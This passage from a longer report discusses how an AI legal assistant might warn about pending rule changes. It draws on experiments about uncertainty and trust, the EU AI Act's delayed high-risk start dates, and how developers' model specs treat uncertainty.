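### Trust after a vaccine announcement proves wrong

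An unexpected rule change may also affect whether people believe the next answer. Most of the relevant experiments come from public health. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, tested this with 328 adults in the United Kingdom in November 2020, before people knew how well Covid-19 vaccines worked.

Participants imagined hearing a government representative announce a vaccine. Half heard that it was 60% effective, had "a very good chance" of working for them, and would allow the government to lift restrictions. The others heard that it was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data did not allow a more precise estimate, and that restrictions might end. Everyone then read that, according to the most reliable research, the vaccine was closer to 40% effective.

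The researchers measured the gap between the two groups using Cohen's *d*, the difference between the groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers.

| | Gap before the new research | Gap after it |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the representative | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| Confidence in the representative | 0.01 | 0.38 |
| Perceived effectiveness of the vaccine | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Intention to get vaccinated | 0.01 | 0.20 |

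All the later gaps favour the uncertain announcement, although the gap in intention was not statistically significant on its own. Batteux and colleagues found that the certain announcement led to a greater loss of both trust and intention (*d* = 0.34 for each). If the answers follow a bell curve, a random person who heard the certain version would have about a 60% chance of losing more trust than a random person who heard the uncertain one.

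The uncertain wording helped only modestly. Trust fell in both groups, by much more than the difference between them. The uncertain announcement also gave a range, explained why the estimate was imprecise, and promised less about restrictions than the other did. Any of these differences might have protected trust. The range was wrong, since 40% lies outside it, which suggests that a speaker can keep some trust without anticipating the outcome.

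Two later experiments support the main result. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2024), in *When evidence changes*, studied 800 people's reactions to a hypothetical Covid-19 vaccine and found, as Batteux and colleagues did, that admitting uncertainty did not lower trust at first. Stedtnitz, Szewach and colleagues (2024), in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, ran a two-stage survey experiment on Covid-19 vaccines with 2,165 people and concluded that the long-term benefits of admitting uncertainty can outweigh the short-term drawbacks. Gretton and Mastroianni (2025), in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, cite both studies as evidence that admitting uncertainty early can make later bad news more acceptable.

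### Who accepts the new advice

Trust matters partly because people have to act on the corrected answer. Mendoza and D'Agostino McGowan (2022), in *Randomized controlled trial*, asked people in the United States how likely they were to clean their mobile phones daily, then told them that health officials advised against daily cleaning. Half also learned that the study behind this advice had tested only landline phones. Everyone then read that new research on mobile phones had led officials to recommend daily cleaning. The analysis covered 596 people.

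| Likely to accept the new advice | No uncertainty disclosed | Uncertainty disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| People not already inclined to clean their phones | 55.0% | 66.8% |
| People already inclined to | 93.4% | 82.1% |

Among people not already inclined to clean their phones, disclosure multiplied the odds of a higher acceptance rating by 1.61 (95% interval 1.15 to 2.25). Among those already inclined to, it multiplied the odds by 0.54, but the interval ran from 0.27 to 1.03, so this decrease could be due to chance. The two effects differed significantly. About 26% of participants were already inclined to clean their phones, so disclosure raised acceptance in this sample by about 6 percentage points overall. In a population where most people already favoured the new advice, the same effects would lower overall acceptance.

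The detail about landlines also gave people a good reason to doubt that the first advice applied to them, and disclosure made them less willing to follow that advice. Mendoza and D'Agostino McGowan tested the disclosure of a specific flaw, which may have different effects from a general admission that evidence is incomplete.

Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) also report, in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, that people's reactions depend on whether the evidence agrees with their beliefs. A 2026 meta-analysis of 28 studies found no overall effect of communicating uncertainty on trust in the source. That average could combine gains among some readers with losses among others. There may also be a benefit that appears only after a reversal, which a study can detect only if it includes one.

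### Whether these results apply to repealed rules

In the vaccine experiment, the first announcement was wrong, because new research put the vaccine's effectiveness nearer 40% than 60%. But an assistant that told a company on 10 December 2024 that it did not have to file was right, and later court orders did not change what the law was that day. A user who understands this has no error to blame the assistant for, so trust may fall less than it did in the experiment.

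But users may not make that distinction, especially if they lost money. They may also read a plain answer as a forecast. "You must file by 1 January" describes the present rule, but a company owner reading it in November would naturally assume that the duty will still exist then. If the assistant had found the pending lawsuits and left them out, the owner could fairly complain, even though the answer was true.

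Research on failed forecasts may therefore be a closer match, but its results are mixed. Batteux and colleagues cite a study in which people lost more trust in financial forecasters who had not acknowledged uncertainty, though they kept the investment. The same paper cites a study of geological forecasts that found no evidence of such a difference after an unlikely event.

The uncertain vaccine announcement is also more like a hedge than a warning that something may change, because it expressed doubt about a present fact. The legal equivalent would be "I'm not sure whether you have to file", which would have been needlessly vague on 10 December. None of these experiments tested a statement like "you don't have to file today, but the government has appealed".

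Studies of changing health guidance are somewhat closer to this question. Gretton and Mastroianni describe an experiment in which a revised recommendation on antibiotics did not reduce the credibility of doctors or medical experts. In another, on red meat and cancer, disagreement among researchers damaged trust more than a change of guidance from a single source. They also report that reminders of changes in Covid-19 guidance could reduce experts' credibility, but that telling people beforehand to expect change as a sign of scientific progress may prevent this. An AI legal assistant would have to give a different reason for expecting change, since a new court order or a new government's policy doesn't mean anyone has learned more about the facts.

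In a direct test, an assistant would give all participants the same correct rule, and researchers would later tell them that a court had suspended it. Half would also learn that the lawsuit was already pending when the assistant answered. If trust fell only in that half, people would be blaming the assistant for not mentioning the lawsuit. If trust fell equally in both halves, they would be blaming it for the change itself, and an advance warning might have to explain that courts and legislatures make such changes.

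The filing duty changed five times, but most experiments include only one reversal. A company that asked after every court order would have received correct answers that contradicted one another, each with a warning that it might not last. Gretton and Mastroianni know of no research on whether repeated statements of uncertainty affect trust over time.

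## Whether to warn separately, and in what words

The American filing duty changed through court orders that came with little notice. The European Union's AI Act is an easier case, because the start date of its rules for high-risk systems changed through a legislative process that anyone could follow for eight months. During that time, the answer to "When do the Act's obligations for high-risk systems begin?" was certain and public, though likely to change.

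### A start date that moved

The *EU AI Act* regulates AI systems by risk and defines high-risk systems in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Annex I lists product-safety laws, and an AI system can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product they cover, such as a medical device. Article 113 of the original Act set a general start date of 2 August 2026 and gave the product-safety group until 2 August 2027.

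In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the obligations until some months after it confirmed that technical standards and other support were ready, with a latest possible start date for each group. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records the amendments Parliament adopted on 26 March 2026. In May, the Council of the European Union was still working from a draft.

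The result was the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It is dated 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the obligations would have begun. It dropped the link to a Commission decision and set fixed dates.

| | Annex III uses | Annex I products |
|---|---|---|
| Original Act | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Commission proposal | Six months after the Commission's decision, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | Twelve months after the decision, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest |
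| Law since 27 July 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The start date also affects which systems must comply. Under Article 111 of the amended Act, a system already on the market before that date comes under the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. A company planning to launch a recruitment tool in October 2026 would have had to comply at launch under the old date, but now it may never have to if it doesn't significantly change the design.

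### Four ways to answer

Suppose that on 15 April 2026 someone asks an assistant about the Annex III date. The assistant is 99% sure that it has read Article 113 correctly and gives the proposal an 80% chance of taking effect before August. Both figures are invented. The chance that the August date is right and stays right is then 0.99 × 0.20, or about 20%.

| Design | Answer on 15 April 2026 |
|---|---|
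| One overall confidence statement | "2 August 2026, but I'm only about 20% sure." |
| As-of date, no forecast | "As of 15 April 2026, the date is 2 August 2026." |
| Separate change warning | "2 August 2026. A proposal before the European Parliament and the Council could postpone this to as late as 2 December 2027." |
| Later notification | "2 August 2026." Then, on 24 July: "The date I gave you is about to move to 2 December 2027." |

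A single figure is short, and for some decisions it is all a person needs. If the company had to sign a non-refundable contract that day, and the contract paid off only if the August date held, 20% would be the right number to use, whatever the source of the doubt. A single figure also suits software that has to pick which of a thousand answers a lawyer should review. But like the 49% figure for the employer and the farmer, it doesn't show most people what to do next. A reader told "only about 20% sure" would probably look up Article 113, find 2 August 2026 there and conclude that the assistant had been too cautious.

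The as-of date isn't a prediction, so no later event can prove it wrong. It adds five words and stays with the answer when someone copies the text into an email, which would have helped the companies that saved FinCEN's January notice. But every answer would carry such a date, so a reader in April would have had no reason to treat this one differently from an answer about a rule that nobody was trying to change.

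An assistant should also take the as-of date from the text in force that it checked, not from a summary's account of when politicians agreed. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated in October 2026, gives 29 May 2026 as the day Parliament and the Council adopted the delay. The regulation itself is dated 8 July. But the new start dates only took effect on 27 July, so neither date shows which start date was law on 15 July.

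With a named change warning, the reader knows what to watch, and anyone who doubts the warning can read the proposal and check its progress. The warning also doesn't cast doubt on the present rule, since "a proposal could postpone this" implies that there is a date to postpone. But the assistant can give such a warning only if the proposal has been introduced and the assistant can find it. A system that retrieves only the law in force, like the date-filtered one for German statutes, would have returned Article 113 and nothing about the delay.

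Notification covers those unannounced changes too. It interrupts the user only when something has happened, and it requires no forecast. A message on 24 July would have been enough for a company that only needed to know the date by August, but too late for one that had spent the spring paying consultants, since most of the money would have been gone by nine days before the deadline. The provider also has to store what each person asked and keep a way of reaching them, which some people won't want, and it can't reach a colleague who got the answer second-hand. An assistant that remembers past conversations could at least correct the old date when the user comes back.

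These designs can be combined. An answer can give an as-of date and a named warning in the same two sentences, and a user with a lot at stake could also ask for a notification. Only the overall confidence figure interferes with the others, because it presents a known event as vague doubt about the answer.

### The answer before and after

While the delay was only a proposal, a good answer to the general question would have read:

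> As of 15 April 2026, they begin on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in products under the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. A proposal before the European Parliament and the Council, COM(2025) 836, could postpone these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It is not law yet, and the current dates stand unless it takes effect first. You may want to check its progress before any spending that could wait, and again in late July.

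The present rule comes first, without a hedge, because there was no doubt about it. "Could postpone" is true whether or not the proposal succeeds. "As late as" matters because the obligations might have begun earlier under the Commission's version. A detailed account of the Commission's mechanism would have described something that never became law. The last two sentences help keep a company from assuming that the delay was certain and doing nothing, or from ignoring it and paying early for work it could have put off.

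The same question now calls for a different answer:

> As of 5 December 2026, they begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 set these dates. It did not postpone the Act's bans or its rules for general-purpose models, which already apply. Missing technical standards helped cause the delay, and most of them were still unfinished in October, so it's worth checking the dates again before you fix a compliance schedule.

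Whether the final sentence belongs there is debatable. It names a cause of change rather than a bill, so it is weaker than the April warning, and an assistant that found a new proposal should name that instead. The argument for keeping it is that the standards have repeatedly been late. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the European standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and an extended one that August. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that Brussels has only given itself more time.

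On the other hand, the amending regulation directs the Commission to have the supporting measures ready in time, expressly to avoid further delays. Fixed dates are also harder to move than a start that depends on a Commission decision, because Parliament and the Council would have to pass another act to move them. A second delay is quite possible, but it is much less likely in December 2026 than the first was in April.

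### When a warning is worth its cost

Almost any rule might change, so an assistant needs some way to decide which changes to mention. Let *L* be the loss to the user if the change comes as a surprise, and *c* the cost of the warning, in attention and in misplaced doubt about the present rule. With *S(h)* as the probability that the rule survives the user's horizon, the assistant should warn if:

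**(1 − *S(h)*) × *L* > *c***

If a surprise would cost €2,000 and a warning costs €20, any chance of change above 1% justifies a warning, because 1% of €2,000 is €20. In general the threshold is *c* divided by *L*:

| Cost of a warning | *L* = €200 | *L* = €2,000 | *L* = €20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| €2 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| €20 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| €200 | Never warn | 10% | 1% |

The €20 is a guess. Nobody has measured *c* for legal answers, and an error in it moves the threshold by the same factor.

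How much the guess at *c* matters depends on the rule. In April 2026, with an 80% chance of delay and €2,000 at stake, the expected loss from staying silent was €1,600, so the warning was worth giving unless it cost more than that, which is hard to imagine. For a rule with no pending change, the guess determines whether to warn. If such a rule changes once in twenty years on average, the chance of change within a year is about 4.9% and the expected loss is about €98, so the assistant should warn if *c* is €20 and stay silent if it is €100. At €20, it would have to warn a user with a one-year horizon about any rule that changes more often than about once a century.

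Much of *c* probably comes from misplaced doubt about the present rule, since reading one more sentence takes only a few seconds. Suppose one warned reader in 200 wrongly stops following the rule and loses €2,000. That adds €10 to the average cost of a warning. If one reader in 20 does so, it adds €100, and the threshold rises to at least 5%. Higher stakes don't lower this threshold when breaking today's rule costs as much as being surprised by tomorrow's, because the chance of change must still exceed the share of readers whom the warning misleads. The experiment proposed earlier, which varies hedges and change warnings separately, would help to estimate that share and therefore *c*.

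*L* should include only losses that a warning can prevent. If a quarter of readers act on the warning, a €2,000 surprise counts as €500 in the formula, and at *c* = €20 the threshold rises from 1% to 4%. A company gains nothing from hearing about a later repeal if it has to comply now anyway. Losses to other people also count, for instance if an employer drops a safety check because a bill might abolish it.

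An assistant rarely knows *L* or *h* exactly, but it can often estimate them from the question. "We're launching in October" gives the horizon and suggests that a good deal of money is involved. Someone writing an essay about the Act has little to lose from a delay. If the question gives no clue and the answer could affect a costly decision, the assistant can ask when the user plans to act, which is more useful than a standard warning.

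### Objections

Readers would soon ignore a warning that appeared on every answer, and the threshold makes this worse if developers set *c*, the burden of a warning, too low. Each unnecessary warning makes the next easier to skip, so *c* should rise with the number of warnings a person sees. A developer could reserve warnings for changes the assistant can name and give every other answer only an as-of date. If 50 of every 1,000 legal answers involved a pending change, one answer in twenty would carry a warning, each naming a specific change. Some unannounced changes will still catch people out, and readers may take the absence of a warning as a promise that the rule is safe, much as they might misread a missing citator flag.

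Some people will take "this may change" to mean they can stop complying. They could easily make that mistake with the AI Act, since "Europe has delayed the AI Act" was a natural summary of the events of July 2026. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* stresses that the delay did not suspend obligations that already applied, including the bans on certain practices and the duties for general-purpose models.

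The same regulation also added obligations. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, including systems that could foreseeably do so and lack reasonable safeguards. Providers of older generative systems also had until that date to start marking their output as artificial. A company that remembered only the word "delayed" could have missed both changes.

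Careful wording reduces this risk but may not remove it. The warning should specify which obligation might change and make clear that it applies until it does. It should also separate what the user can lawfully put off from what is already due. In April 2026, a company could lawfully delay an optional purchase, but ignoring the August date would have risked breaking the law if the vote failed. Hiding the proposal would not have been safe either, because companies could read about it in the news without being reminded that the August date still applied.

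Forecasts about legislation can also look partisan. "The next government will probably repeal this" is a prediction about an election, and supporters of the present government may hear it as a wish. An assistant can avoid most of this by reporting how far a proposal has advanced and leaving out who is likely to win the election. It also has to use the same test to decide which bills to mention, whichever party sponsors them. For example, it could mention every bill that has passed a committee and would change the rule in question. Otherwise, its warnings could favor one party even if each one is accurate.

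Even a proposal's own wording can favour one side. The EU regulation calls itself a "simplification", and its preamble gives missing standards and late national authorities as reasons for the delay. Raposo calls the changes more cosmetic than real. An assistant that says the proposal would "simplify" the obligations adopts its supporters' description. It can avoid deciding who is right by saying that the proposal would "postpone" them.

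The forecast may also turn out to be wrong. A company told that a delay was 80% likely might have stopped preparing, and if the vote had slipped past 2 August, the company could fairly have complained, even if 80% was a reasonable estimate. A named warning is safer because "a proposal could postpone this" would still have been true if the proposal had failed. Anyone can check such a statement against the public record on the day, unlike an 80% forecast.

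Saying only that "a bill would repeal this" can also mislead, because bills pass at very different rates in Washington and London. Giving the bill's stage helps somewhat, and a reader who doesn't know the system also needs a rough likelihood, such as "few bills at this stage become law". A percentage is worth adding when the user asks for one or has to weigh a definite cost against the chance of a change. It should be worded so that readers apply it to the change and not to the present rule, as in "an 80% chance that the delay takes effect before August".

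### What developers ask of their models

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's guidelines for how its models should behave, included a section on expressing uncertainty (OpenAI, 2025). Its rule of thumb was that the model should mention uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, influence what the user does. The model was supposed to consider how uncertain it was and how much harm a wrong answer could cause. These considerations resembled the left-hand side of the threshold above, but the section had no explicit counterpart to *c*.

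That section listed five causes of uncertainty, including outdated information, "due to the model's knowledge cutoff or rapidly changing circumstances", and predictions of future states. OpenAI therefore separated doubt about whether an answer is still right from doubt about what happens next. The German tenant and the April 2026 question fit neither category. The information was up to date, and the user had asked for a rule, not a prediction, so a model could have followed both items exactly without mentioning the coming change. The general rule of thumb would have covered the change only if the model regarded it as uncertainty about its answer.

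Two other instructions affect the wording. By default, the model was to express doubt in ordinary language and avoid percentages unless the user or developer asked for them. That suits a named warning well. OpenAI also ranked possible outcomes from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

This ranking makes sense for doubt about a present fact, but it could discourage warnings about pending changes. Suppose a developer trains a model with graders who use this ranking to mark answers to the April question. "2 August 2026" on its own would count as a confident right answer. If the graders mistook a sentence about the proposal for a hedge, the more useful answer, which includes that sentence, would get the lower mark, and the model would learn to leave the proposal out. Grading instructions would have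 to state that a warning about a real pending change is not a hedge.

OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec more than once. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) report that an August update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and removed guidance written for older models. The current version, which OpenAI announced on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is organised around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), that value includes being truthful about what the model is unsure of.

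A change warning arguably fits better under another of the five values, strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Even when the model has no doubt about the present rule, the user needs to hear about the proposal to make a good choice. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new version with the old and finds them philosophically and practically similar, so the move to five values probably changes little about how a model should treat a rule that is likely to change.

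Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the character and values the company wants its Claude models to have. In the version released in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence, and to share relevant information by default. These two separate duties match the distinction between confidence and volatility quite well. Calibration governs how sure Claude should sound about 2 August 2026, while the duty to share information is a reason to mention the proposal even though nobody asked about it. Both principles are general, so Claude has to judge whether a particular bill is relevant enough to mention.

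*Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies around the world have begun to publish model specs, but that little independent guidance exists on how to write them. Another developer who wanted change warnings could add one instruction: when a rule is correct today but an identifiable event may change it before the user acts, state the rule without hedging, name the event, and say when to check again.

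A written instruction would not guarantee that models follow it. OpenAI says that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out. Guo and Wolfe's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026) presents tests that measure how well models follow the Spec. Developers could test change warnings in the same way, using questions about laws that were being amended on a known date. For the AI Act in April 2026, a grader could check separately whether the model gave 2 August as the date in the current law, found the proposed amendment, and made clear that it was not yet law.
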